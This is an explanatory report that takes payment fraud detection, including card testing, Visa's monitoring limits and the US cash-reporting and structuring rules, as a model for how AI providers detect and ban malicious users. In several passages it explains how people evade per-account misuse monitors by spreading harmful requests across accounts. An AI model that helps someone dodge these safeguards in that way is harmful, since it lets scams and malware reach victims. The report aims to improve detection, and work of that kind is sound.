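# Payment fraud detection as a model for finding and banning malicious users of language models

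## What payment networks and AI providers can see of their users

Payment fraud detection means finding the few payments made by thieves and money launderers among very large numbers of card payments and bank transfers. Banks and card networks use automatic scoring, human investigators and rules about who may hold an account. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do similar work against people who use the models to write malware, run scams or copy the models themselves. They check who signs up, score what people type, connect accounts that seem to belong together, and ban users they judge malicious.

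Banks have been detecting fraud for much longer than AI companies have been looking for malicious users, so their methods are an obvious model. How well those methods transfer depends first on what each company can observe, and in both industries the relevant facts are spread across several firms.

### The path of a card payment

An ordinary card purchase involves the cardholder, the merchant, the merchant's bank (the acquirer), a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the cardholder's bank (the issuer). *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook for bank examiners from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, describes the process. The merchant's terminal or website sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, which forwards them through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks the cardholder's account and approves or declines the purchase, and its response returns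 by the same route within seconds. Later, the issuer pays the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer pays the merchant. If the cardholder disputes the purchase, the issuer can reverse it through a chargeback, which the acquirer has to cover if the merchant cannot pay.

Each party to a card payment sees different information. The merchant knows what the customer is buying and, for an online order, the delivery address, but can't see the card's purchases elsewhere. The acquirer sees all its merchants' card sales, whichever banks issued the cards, so it is well placed to notice a dishonest merchant. The issuer knows the customer's name and sees every purchase on the card.

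The network handles traffic between all these banks and can learn a good deal about how someone uses a card, mostly without seeing names. Ron Green, Mastercard's chief security officer, told a Canadian House of Commons committee in 2019 that "we know a 16-digit number that belongs to an issuing bank". The rest of the message is the date, time and amount, according to Green's evidence as reproduced on openparliament.ca. For fraud prevention, Mastercard's *Global Privacy Notice* also lists IP addresses, location data, fraud scores and items purchased. Visa's *Global Privacy Notice* mentions item-level data "in some instances", along with billing and shipping details. Visa still sends cardholders to their issuer with questions about a particular transaction.

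At American Express and Discover, by contrast, the issuer and the acquirer are the same company, so one firm sees both the customer and the shop. But no card company or bank sees all of a person's finances. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) points out that a bank sees only its own transactions, so someone with accounts at three banks looks like three separate customers.

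### The path of a request to a language model

A person usually reaches a language model by logging in to an app or website. A developer's software reaches it through an API (application programming interface), using a key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. A safety classifier, an automatic system that looks for harmful content, then scores the request. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the classifier uses the request and the conversation so far to assign a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. The provider refuses requests that score too high. Otherwise the model answers, and the provider may log both the request and the answer.

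An AI provider has the full text of what a user asked for, and no party to a card payment has a comparable record of what the customer wanted. The provider may know little more about the user than an email address, a payment method and a network address.

A stored log of conversations matters because a classifier that reads one conversation cannot compare it with others. Until June 2026, some business customers could use all of Anthropic's models under an agreement that the company would store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended that for the company's most capable models and introduced 30-day storage. One reason was an attack in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that automated systems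 have flagged, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Some eligible organisations are still temporarily exempt from storage, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the real-time classifiers still apply to their traffic.

Many businesses buy access through a cloud platform instead, in which case another company may hold the log. Amazon's platform, Bedrock, offers models from several developers. As of November 2026, AWS's *Data retention* policy says that Amazon keeps requests to Claude Fable 5 and its successors for up to 30 days and carries out any human review itself, and that Anthropic does not receive the content. In June 2026, the same page required customers to let Amazon share the data with the model's provider. For most OpenAI models, Amazon stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon writes to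 account holders about suspected violations and may suspend those who do not reply. An actor with some accounts at Anthropic and others on Bedrock therefore leaves part of the evidence with each company, and neither can see all of it unless they exchange information.

In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), Anthropic offers to let businesses keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic, and any warning goes to the customer's staff. This suits detecting misuse of a stolen key or misuse by a rogue employee. It looks less suited to detecting someone with accounts at twenty organisations, because each organisation's security team would see only a fragment of the activity.

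AI providers can see the least about customers of proxy resellers, which sell access to a model through accounts they control. The provider sees the reseller's accounts but cannot tell how many people use them. A close counterpart in payments is what the OCC calls factoring, in which a merchant runs another business's sales through its own account, so the acquirer handles payments for a business it never screened. In the lawful version, a payment facilitator openly processes payments for many small merchants, and the acquirer must register the facilitator and take responsibility for what those merchants do.

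### The stages that both systems share

For all these differences, banks and AI providers do roughly the same things in roughly the same order.

| Stage | Payments | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up check | Know-your-customer check by the bank; vetting of merchants by the acquirer | Contact and payment details; stricter verification for some kinds of account |
| Scoring | A risk score for each payment | A classifier score for each request |
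| Account linking | Shared addresses, devices and payees | Shared payment methods, network addresses, timing and wording |
| Human review | Investigators at the bank | Reviewers at the provider, the cloud platform or the business customer |
| Sanction | Declined payment, blocked card, closed account | Refused request, suspension, ban |
| Appeal | Chargeback disputes; complaints to the bank | Appeals to the provider |
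| Information-sharing | Warnings between banks; reports to the authorities | Technical indicators for other AI companies, cloud platforms and authorities |

A know-your-customer check verifies who a customer is, before or during service. AI companies do less of this, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports tighter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had exploited most to create fraudulent accounts. Account linking uses payment, device, network, timing or content data to infer that several accounts belong to one actor. The same publication describes a campaign in which accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

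Appeals in card payments follow a fixed procedure. A merchant can answer a chargeback with documents that support the sale, the issuer can charge the sale back a second time, and the acquirer can then ask the network to arbitrate. This procedure only settles who pays for a purchase, so it doesn't help a customer whose bank has closed their account, which is closer to a ban from an AI service.

In the United States, banks that register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, may warn each other about suspected fraud. But the law bars them from sharing the confidential suspicious activity reports they file with the authorities, or revealing that a report exists (American Banker, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, 2026). Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

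### Fraud and money laundering

Banks run these stages against two crimes. One of them, payment fraud, has a victim who can report it, and this difference matters a great deal for AI. A cardholder who finds a strange charge complains, and under US rules has 60 days to report a disputed credit card charge. The issuer learns from the complaint which of its past decisions were wrong, and banks train their detectors on chargebacks. Victims' reports also make it possible to measure fraud, at least partly. American consumers reported losses of $15.9 billion in 2025, in 3 million reports, according to American Banker.

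Money laundering, the movement of criminal proceeds to hide where they came from, usually goes unreported by the people involved, because both the sender and the receiver want the transfer to succeed. Altman and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate of $0.8 trillion to $2 trillion a year, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the total is. Most laundering goes undetected, so bank records label many criminal transfers as innocent. Some innocent transfers are also labelled as criminal. *AMLgentex* (2025), a study that simulates laundering data, notes that a transaction a bank has reported is not a confirmed crime, and that the authorities give banks little feedback about which reports were right. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) contrasts fraud decisions, which have to be made within seconds, with laundering investigations, which happen afterwards and use a longer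 history of transactions.

Most misuse of language models resembles laundering in this respect. A user who gets help with malware has no reason to report it, and the people the malware later harms may never learn which model helped write it. The main exception is stolen credentials, since a company whose API key is used by a thief has good reason to contact the provider and dispute the bill. For other misuse, the provider must judge its detectors largely against the opinions of its own reviewers, because few outsiders can tell it what it missed.

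### Base rates and innocent users

Even a detector with good labels faces an arithmetic problem, which three measures describe. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are abusive. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are abusive.

Suppose that a provider has 10 million users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is malicious. That makes 1,000 abusers and 9,999,000 other people. A detector that catches 90% of the abusers finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else, it flags 9,999 innocent users. Precision is 900 divided by 10,899, or about 8%, and for every abuser on the list there are eleven people who did nothing wrong. In general, where *r* is the share of abusers that the detector catches, *b* the base rate and *f* the false positive rate,

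precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Because *b* is so small, the innocent term dominates. To make even half the flags correct, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.1% to about 0.009%. Current monitors have far higher false positive rates. The monitors Brown and colleagues built to find attacks spread over several accounts wrongly refused about 1.5% to 4.3% of harmless conversations, depending on the setting. These rates are per conversation, and one user can have many conversations, so they do not convert directly into rates per user. But if 1.5% of the innocent users in the example were flagged, that would be about 150,000 people.

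The other way to improve precision is to look where abuse is more common. Suppose that 1 in 10 of the accounts that share a payment card with a banned account is malicious. The same detector, applied only to those accounts, would have a precision of 99%. Much of the value of account linking comes from this effect, but it also makes wrong links a concern, because they put innocent people in a group where the provider is more likely to believe the detector. The harm from false positives also depends on how the provider responds to a flag, since ten thousand needless bans would cut people off from their work, whereas the same number of needless refusals would be a nuisance.

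### Misuse that no single account reveals

Many of these systems use a *per-user threshold*, the level of suspicious activity at which a company reviews, limits or bans a single account. Suppose a librarian looks into any library card with more than ten books out. A collector who wants all sixty of the library's books on orchids can borrow ten on each of six cards. No card passes the limit, so the librarian would have to compare the six cards to find out why the orchid books are gone. Lowering the limit to five would make the collector use twelve cards, but the librarian would then also look into families who borrow more than five books for a holiday.

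In *distributed misuse*, an actor does the same thing with harmful intent, spreading misuse over several accounts so that no single account looks harmful. In a related case, a cyber-espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split their work into small tasks that looked like routine security checks. Anthropic recognised the operation by piecing together separate sessions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that Anthropic did not specify how the attackers had divided the work among accounts. Banning the accounts involved helped stop them.

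Comparing accounts is difficult because innocent users can also send similar requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied the case in which a provider has only the text of the requests to go on. It found that ordinary users coordinate all the time, such as when students send the same homework problem or companies run the same script from several accounts. A monitor can pick out a campaign only if its accounts look more alike, and more unusual, than any innocent group active that week.

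Payment firms can use more than text. They make accounts harder to open, connect those that share an owner and warn each other about the fraudsters they find. Each measure makes it harder to add another account, and *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* lists new payment and verification details among the burdens on anyone who rotates between accounts on an AI service. Nine cases, four from payments and five from AI, bear on whether such a pipeline can catch AI misuse when every account stays below the threshold.

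## Card payments: scoring transactions and catching card testing

An issuer has to approve or decline a purchase while the customer waits, before anyone can know whether the payment is fraudulent, so it relies on an estimate of the risk. Visa and Mastercard calculate a risk score for each payment and send it to the issuer. Processors such as Stripe, which handle card payments for online merchants, calculate their own scores on the merchant's side.

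### What goes into a risk score

A payment request contains little beyond the merchant, the card, the amount and the time. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe how a working fraud system combines these facts with the card's history, such as average weekly spending, the usual number of purchases per day and where the holder last shopped. The system can then detect when a purchase that looks ordinary by itself is unusual for the cardholder. Investigators write some scoring rules by hand. An example rule gives a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. Such rules catch only the tricks that investigators already know. The system therefore also uses a statistical model trained on past payments, which can weigh many facts at once.

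Networks and processors can also draw on what happens at other banks and shops. Visa evaluates up to 400 attributes of each payment for Visa Advanced Authorization, the score it supplies to issuers. In an older case study, Visa (2024) put the number above 500 and mentioned two years of account history. Mastercard's counterpart, Decision Intelligence, uses information about the account, purchase, merchant and device. The Pro version, which Mastercard (2024) announced that February, also assesses the relationships between them.

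Stripe's system, Radar, scores transactions using more than 1,000 characteristics, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023. One is the number of cards previously used from the same IP address. A high number may mean that someone is testing stolen cards, or only that many people share an office network, so the model combines it with the other characteristics.

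| System | Time needed (company figures) | Output | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Advanced Authorization | Under 1 millisecond to analyse the attributes | Risk score | The issuer, through its own rules |
| Mastercard Decision Intelligence Pro | Under 50 milliseconds | Risk score | The issuer |
| Stripe Radar | Under 100 milliseconds | Several scores from 0 to 99 | The merchant, through a risk setting and its own rules |

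Visa and Mastercard let the issuer decide whether to decline a payment. With Visa Risk Manager, a bank can combine Visa's score with more than 70 other details of the payment and write rules for what to decline. Merchants that use Stripe choose settings that range from "maximize protection" to "maximize revenue", according to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*. Two businesses can treat the same payment differently because one tolerates more fraud.

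Most published performance figures come from the companies that sell these systems. Visa credits its score with preventing $30 billion of fraud in the year to June 2024. Mastercard reported that the Pro version detected 20% more fraud on average in its initial modelling, and that false positives fell by more than 85% in its own analysis. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* puts worldwide card fraud losses at $33.41 billion in 2024, only 1.2% less than the year before.

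Stripe estimates that about 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and says that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds, and Radar would block about 1,000 genuine payments by mistake. So even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be genuine. If it caught half the frauds, about two thirds would be. Still, Radar's false positive rate is far lower than the rate of at least 1.5% for Brown and colleagues' AI monitors.

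### When to decline a payment

A company that scores transactions must also choose the score at which it declines them. The right threshold depends on how much it costs to approve a fraudulent payment and how much it costs to decline a legitimate one.

Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through, and *C* the cost of declining a good customer. Approving the payment costs *pL* on average, because the loss occurs only if the payment is fraudulent. Declining it costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, because the company loses a good customer's business only if the payment is genuine. The company should decline when

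*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is $200 and *C* is $10, the cut-off is 10/210, or about 4.8%, so the company should decline even a payment that is 95% likely to be genuine. At the cut-off, it turns away twenty good customers for each fraud it stops. Turning them away costs $200 in total, which equals the loss it avoids.

The cut-off falls as the possible loss grows. With *C* still at $10, a possible loss of $2,000 lowers it to about 0.5%, and one of $20 raises it to 33%. In practice *C* often grows with the purchase too, since a merchant loses more profit by turning away a large order.

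*L* also depends on who pays for the fraud. Under a procedure called 3D Secure, the issuer authenticates the customer during an online purchase, sometimes with an extra challenge. If the authentication succeeds, liability for fraud usually moves from the merchant to the issuer. The merchant then has little to lose from approving a suspicious payment, so it may approve one that the issuer would rather decline.

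Many companies can also check a payment before deciding. Suppose a check costs $3 in staff time or customer patience and always gives the right answer. With the same $200 and $10, checking is the cheapest choice when *p* is between 1.5% and 70%. The company should approve payments below that range and decline those above it. Real checks are sometimes wrong, which narrows the range. Stripe automates part of this by sending some medium-risk payments through 3D Secure.

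This arithmetic helps only if *p* is accurate. To check whether 5% of payments with a 5% score are fraudulent, a company has to learn what happened to those payments afterwards.

### How chargebacks label past payments

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe two main ways a card company learns whether a payment was fraudulent. First, investigators call the holders of cards that have raised an alert and ask whether they made the payment, which gives a quick answer but covers very few payments. Second, cardholders dispute payments they don't recognise. How soon they do so varies, because some check their statements every day and others rarely do, and the paperwork adds further delay. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the system records it as genuine.

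Counting payments as good unless the cardholder complains makes it easy to label millions of them, but a fraud that the cardholder never notices goes into the training data as a good payment. The labels also arrive late, so a model trained on last month's complaints may miss a method that thieves took up last week.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues deal with the delay by training one model on investigators' recent findings and another on the older, more complete labels, and combining their predictions. If they trained a single model on everything, the few recent labels would have little influence among the millions of older ones. They tested the approach on more than 75 million online card payments from three years and found it effective. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same division, with an adjustable weight for how much each model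 contributes.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that automatic blocking hides the labels that would have shown whether a payment was fraudulent, because a declined payment cannot lead to a chargeback. If a detector wrongly blocks every purchase of concert tickets from a particular town, the company sees no chargebacks or successful purchases, and gets no evidence of the mistake unless customers complain. Visa's $30 billion is an estimate for the same reason, since nobody can observe how many of the declined payments would have been fraudulent. Stripe's 0.1% has a similar weakness, and its engineer doesn't explain how the company identifies the payments it blocked by mistake.

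Even confirmed fraud can be missing from the labels. According to Stripe, some issuers settle fraud cases internally and never report them to the card network. Radar therefore separately scores the chance that a payment will lead to a fraud dispute, the chance that the issuer will send an early warning about it, and the chance that it is fraudulent whether or not anyone reports it. The last score is closest to what a merchant wants to know, but it is the hardest to verify.

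### What investigators have time to check

Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may start ignoring alerts if too many are false. The researchers model a process that ranks the day's payments by risk and sends investigators the top *k*, the number they have time to check. The researchers judge a detector by how many frauds it places in the top *k*, rather than by its average accuracy over all payments.

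Staffing can therefore matter more than the cost calculation. If 5,000 payments a day are worth checking but the company has staff for 500, the other 4,500 go unchecked. This makes it hard to find an attack whose payments are each only slightly suspicious, because they may all rank too low to be checked.

It also biases what the company learns. Investigators mostly look at payments the model already considers risky, so they seldom discover fraud that it scores as safe. One solution is to check some payments at random. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes that a company automate decisions only in the score ranges where random audits support it. For each range, the company uses the audit results to calculate an upper limit on the likely error rate. It then adds an allowance for how much fraud may have changed since the audit, and automates only if the total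 is below a maximum it chose in advance.

Deng proves that some assumption about change over time is unavoidable, because audits only cover past payments. The same audit results are possible whether all the payments being approved automatically now are genuine or all are fraudulent. In tests with simulated audits on three financial datasets, with no allowance for change, the method automated 67% to 84% of cases. Reviewers still had to look at 24% to 46% of cases, partly because audits add to their work. Automation was delayed when there were too few audits, but doing too many used up the staff time it was supposed to save.

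### Why card testing needs a network's view

Thieves who buy a list of stolen card numbers don't know which cards still work. They find out through card testing, in which a program tries to make a very small payment with each card or save it on a website as a payment method. The thieves can then use the working cards for larger purchases or sell them. In a related attack called enumeration, the program guesses card numbers, expiry dates and security codes until a combination works. Visa (2024) puts the losses from enumeration at $1.1 billion a year. Stolen numbers are plentiful. *How payments fraud is growing in scale and sophistication* (Beller, 2026) cites an estimate that code that thieves put on retailers' payment pages compromised over 23 million online transactions in 2025.

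The cost rule sets the cut-off too high for card tests if *L* covers only the test payment. For a $1 test, with *C* still at $10, the cut-off is 10/11, or 91%, so the issuer would approve nearly every test. Most of the harm comes later, when a thief uses the card that passed. If an approved test leads to another $100 of fraud on average, *L* becomes $101 and the cut-off falls to about 9%.

Visa's figures support counting the fraud that follows a card test. A Visa brochure (2025) puts the fraud rate on enumerated accounts at 22 times the rate on regular accounts. Of the enumerated accounts that had fraud, 33% had the first case within five days of the approved test. Visa's 2024 press release presents the same 33% as a share of all enumerated accounts, a much stronger claim. In either version, an issuer that detects the test has little time to replace the card.

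A test is hard to recognise from the card alone, since each card may receive only one or two small payments. A merchant sees only the cards failing at its own checkout, and an issuer sees only the tests on its own cards. Visa analyses every online payment on its network, so it can notice, for example, that cards from one issuer's number range are failing at dozens of unrelated shops. It then alerts the merchants under attack and the issuers whose number ranges are being tested. It has counted over 750 affected issuers and 2,000 affected merchants.

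In May 2024, Visa (2024) announced a score that issuers can use to stop individual tests, offered first in the United States. Visa trained the underlying model on more than 15 billion payments. It uses up to 182 attributes and returns a two-digit score in 20 milliseconds. Scores from 1 to 29 mean low risk and scores from 95 to 99 very high risk, with three bands in between. Visa says the model produces 85% fewer false positives than other risk models because it focuses on signals specific to enumeration. The issuer still decides whether to decline the payment.

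Stripe describes a wave of card-testing attacks between February and August 2022. At the peak, it blocked more than 20 million tests a day. Merchants owe a fee for each attempt, so a small shop could go bankrupt within hours. Card networks didn't supply labels showing which payments were tests, so Stripe had to develop its own way of labelling them before it could train a detector. It also limited how many requests its system would accept in a short period, and cut the time needed to launch an improved model from a day or two to an hour. Stripe reports that these changes halved the number of successful attacks without blocking more legitimate payments.

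Stripe's engineers also tried adding an input to Radar that indicated whether a business was under a distributed attack. This helped less than they expected because the model had already learned to infer this from its other inputs. Stripe now offers merchants a setting that temporarily lowers the blocking threshold during an attack, which catches more fraud but also blocks more payments that would normally go through.

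In 2025, Stripe introduced a larger model, trained on tens of billions of payments, that considers recent activity by the buyer, card, device and merchant together. Stripe says the model raised the detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. The page for *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, gives the change as 59% to 97%, a relative increase of 64%. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model at Visa that combines consumers' behaviour with network signals such as response codes. It reports a 111% improvement over Visa's existing systems in detecting abnormal behaviour. Both results come from the companies' own staff, and Stripe's announcement includes no false positive rate.

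These results are encouraging for detecting distributed misuse of AI, since they show that a company can recognise an attack even when the activity on each card looks harmless. But card testing is profitable only in bulk, and millions of nearly identical payments form a strong pattern. Someone who splits one harmful project into twenty differently worded requests across five AI accounts leaves much less evidence.

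### Visa's limits for merchants and their banks

A shop with a poorly protected checkout may lose little when thieves test cards there, compared with the banks that suffer the later fraud. The Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program gives shops and their acquirers a reason to care. Each month, Visa adds up fraud reports and disputes over online and other remote payments, and divides the total by the number of settled payments. It also measures what share of a merchant's payment attempts were enumeration. Visa (2025) sets these levels:

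| Who | Level | Minimum number per month |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% | 1,500 fraud reports and disputes |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% | 1,500 fraud reports and disputes |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% | 1,500 fraud reports and disputes |
| Merchant, enumeration | 20% of payment attempts | 300,000 enumerated attempts |

On 1 April 2026, the limit fell from 2.2% to 1.5% in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Latin America already had the lower limit. According to Visa's fact sheet, the limit remains 2.2% in central and eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, with a smaller minimum number of cases. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*, which covers card network rule changes from October 2026 onwards, lists no further change to these levels.

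Visa counts a merchant as excessive only if it reaches both enumeration levels. The payment processor Checkout.com explains in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP* that Visa counts the attempts with its own attack-detection system, and that a breach can lead to fees. Declined attempts count too, so a merchant can't stay below the limit just by relying on issuers to decline the tests.

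Attackers can stay under the enumeration limit by spreading their tests across merchants, just as they can stay under a per-user threshold by spreading activity across accounts. A million tests spread evenly over 100 merchants come to 10,000 each, far below the limit of 300,000. This weakness matters less for Visa than it would for an AI service that depended on per-user thresholds, because Visa finds attacks by scoring every online payment across its network. It uses the monthly count to make merchants and acquirers improve their controls.

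### A tested card and an attempted purchase from Anthropic

AI companies are merchants, so card testing can be an early sign that someone is about to open an account with a stolen card. *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack*, from Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about cyber threats and fraud, describes one such case. The company followed a stolen card through a merchant that a Chinese-operated card-testing service was known to abuse.

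The card first appeared there on 28 September 2025, probably soon after someone stole its details. A second test followed on 10 October and two more on 21 October, which the analysts took as a sign that the card had changed hands. On 22 October, someone tried to use it to spend about $200 on Anthropic's platform, but Anthropic detected and blocked the attempt.

Any single test payment would have been weak evidence of fraud to the issuer, since small payments at online shops are common. The merchant's history of card testing was the useful evidence. A bank that knew this history could have replaced the card, or raised its risk score, more than three weeks before the attempted purchase. Recorded Future sells lists of such merchants, so it has an interest in presenting the case as a warning others missed.

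The title of Recorded Future's report ties the card to the state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but the evidence for that is weak. Recorded Future writes that it "cannot definitively link" the two, and relies on similarities in timing and infrastructure. The timing is also doubtful, because Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the detection of the operation to mid-September, before the first recorded test of the card and more than a month before the attempted purchase. The case is stronger evidence that someone tried to pay for AI access with a stolen card than that the buyer was involved in espionage.

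Recorded Future advises merchants whose products could be misused to compare the cardholder's details with the account registration. A mismatch alone isn't reason enough to block anyone, since people sometimes pay with a partner's or employer's card, but it can justify acting sooner on other suspicious signs. AI companies can also buy some of this analysis from Stripe, which says it serves 78% of the companies on the *Forbes* list of 50 leading AI firms. Stripe's *How Radar works* lists a signal for customers with multiple accounts in the company's most expensive Radar plan.

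### Harm that nobody reports or prices

If the $200 payment had gone through, the cardholder could have disputed it, and Anthropic would have learned from the chargeback that somebody had paid for the account with a stolen card. The chargeback would not have shown what that person did with the model. A malicious user who pays with their own card generates no chargeback.

A company can build a card-testing detector without ready-made labels, but Visa and Stripe can still check their work because cardholders report fraud on the cards that passed a test. An AI provider rarely gets such confirmation. It could follow Deng's approach and have staff review random conversations. But if 1 conversation in 10,000 were abusive, staff would have to read about 10,000 to find one, and nearly all the others would be private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. Staff might also miss the abusive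 conversation if it contained only a harmless-looking part of a larger project.

The provider also has no agreed values for *L* and *C*. *C* is much higher for a ban than for a refusal, and the possible losses vary far more. If a needless refusal costs $1 and the harm from answering would be $100, the provider should refuse at a probability of about 1%. If the harm would be $1 million, it should refuse at one in a million, which is too small to estimate reliably from a classifier score. For distributed misuse, the provider must also decide how much of the total harm to assign to each request, just as an issuer must include later fraud in the cost of a $1 test.

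Card issuers and merchants can base *L* on their own financial records, because the chargeback rules determine which of them pays for a fraudulent purchase. The harm from AI misuse falls mostly on people outside the provider, such as scam victims, and no comparable procedure charges the provider for their losses. The provider therefore has to choose a value for those losses when it sets a threshold.

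## Cash reports: the $10,000 threshold and the crime of staying under it

US law sets a public cut-off for reporting cash, unlike a card issuer's cut-off, which customers never learn and the issuer can change whenever fraud changes. A bank must send the government a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The Treasury chose that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation.

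The report records who handed over or collected the cash, who they were acting for, the accounts and the amounts. It is not an accusation. Casinos and money services businesses, such as money transmitters, must file it too. Investigators mostly use the reports to look up people they already suspect. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, estimates that 91% of law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports have used them to develop leads in existing cases.

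Adjusted for inflation, the original $10,000 threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Because the figure has stayed fixed, it now covers far more ordinary business, which may be one reason annual filings rose from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. GAO calculated that a $20,000 threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65%.

The threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026, but it may rise. A Senate bill would raise it to $30,000, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). In January 2026, a House committee approved a separate bill to raise it. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

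The government has lowered the threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border. From April to September 2025, the Treasury unit FinCEN made money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes report cash transactions above $200. Later orders set the level at $1,000. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order from September 2026 for parts of Texas and New Mexico. The orders increase scrutiny where abuse seems more common. In 2023, investigators opened 9.8% of the recent reports from money services businesses, compared with 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. This gives some support for choosing money services businesses, but doesn't show whether $1,000 is a sensible level.

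### Adding up a day's cash

A threshold that applied to each deposit separately would be easy to avoid, so since 1987 banks have had to add some transactions together. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All its US branches count as one bank, and money deposited at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day.

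Suppose that a bakery has one account and makes these deposits:

| When and where | Who brings the cash | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday evening, night safe at the Elm Street branch | The owner | $3,000 |
| Monday morning, counter at the Main Street branch | An employee | $4,500 |
| Monday afternoon, counter at the station branch | The owner | $3,200 |

All three deposits count as Monday's and total $10,700, so the bank must file a report, even though each was under $5,000 and two different people brought the cash. If the bakery also withdrew $2,000 on Monday, the bank would not subtract that amount, because it adds up cash in and cash out separately.

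The bakery is an easy case because all the money goes into one account. BankersOnline's *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint?* (2012), a trade website's answer to a banker, discusses a wife who deposits $4,000 in a couple's joint account on the same day her husband deposits $7,000 in a business account. The bank doesn't add these together, because different people made the deposits for different owners. FinCEN considered a man who owned three companies and paid all their employees from one company's account. It ruled that whether such companies count as one person depends on all the facts and circumstances.

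To add up one person's cash transactions, a bank also has to identify whoever makes each one, even if that person isn't its customer. Some banks told GAO that they record the person's identity for every cash transaction, while one large bank said it starts at $500 and three others said they do so only above $10,000. The bank that starts at $500 said it often collects information it never needs. Combining transactions can also produce unwieldy reports. One large bank described reports that listed more than 750 people and businesses, and some investigators said that large combined reports can mix unrelated parties and make the money harder to follow.

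### Why Congress made splitting a crime

Aggregation only covers transactions at one bank on one day. In 1985 and 1986, several appeals courts held that customers who kept their transactions small had broken no law, because the bank had no duty to report them. Congress responded later in 1986 by making it a crime to avoid the reports this way, under what is now section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code. Without such a law, the people investigators most wanted to find could have avoided the reports, and prosecutors would have had to prove where the money came from before they could act.

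The offence, called structuring, is much broader than the aggregation rule. It covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the reporting requirement. Identical deposits can therefore be legal or criminal depending on the depositor's purpose.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the government had to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000. After learning that a large cash payment would be reported, he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks. The law at the time punished people who broke it "willfully", and the Court overturned his conviction because knowing about the banks' duty to report and trying to avoid it was not enough to meet that standard. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for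 the majority, noted that people may structure cash for reasons other than hiding a crime, such as fear that a report would attract burglars or a wish to keep a former spouse from learning of their wealth.

Congress reversed the effect of the decision within months. The Money Laundering Suppression Act of 1994 gave structuring its own penalty provision, which omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but not that the defendant knew that structuring was a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

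### Money taken from small businesses

The government could also use civil forfeiture, which lets it take property connected with an offence without convicting anyone. This made the structuring law risky for shops and restaurants that handled a lot of cash.

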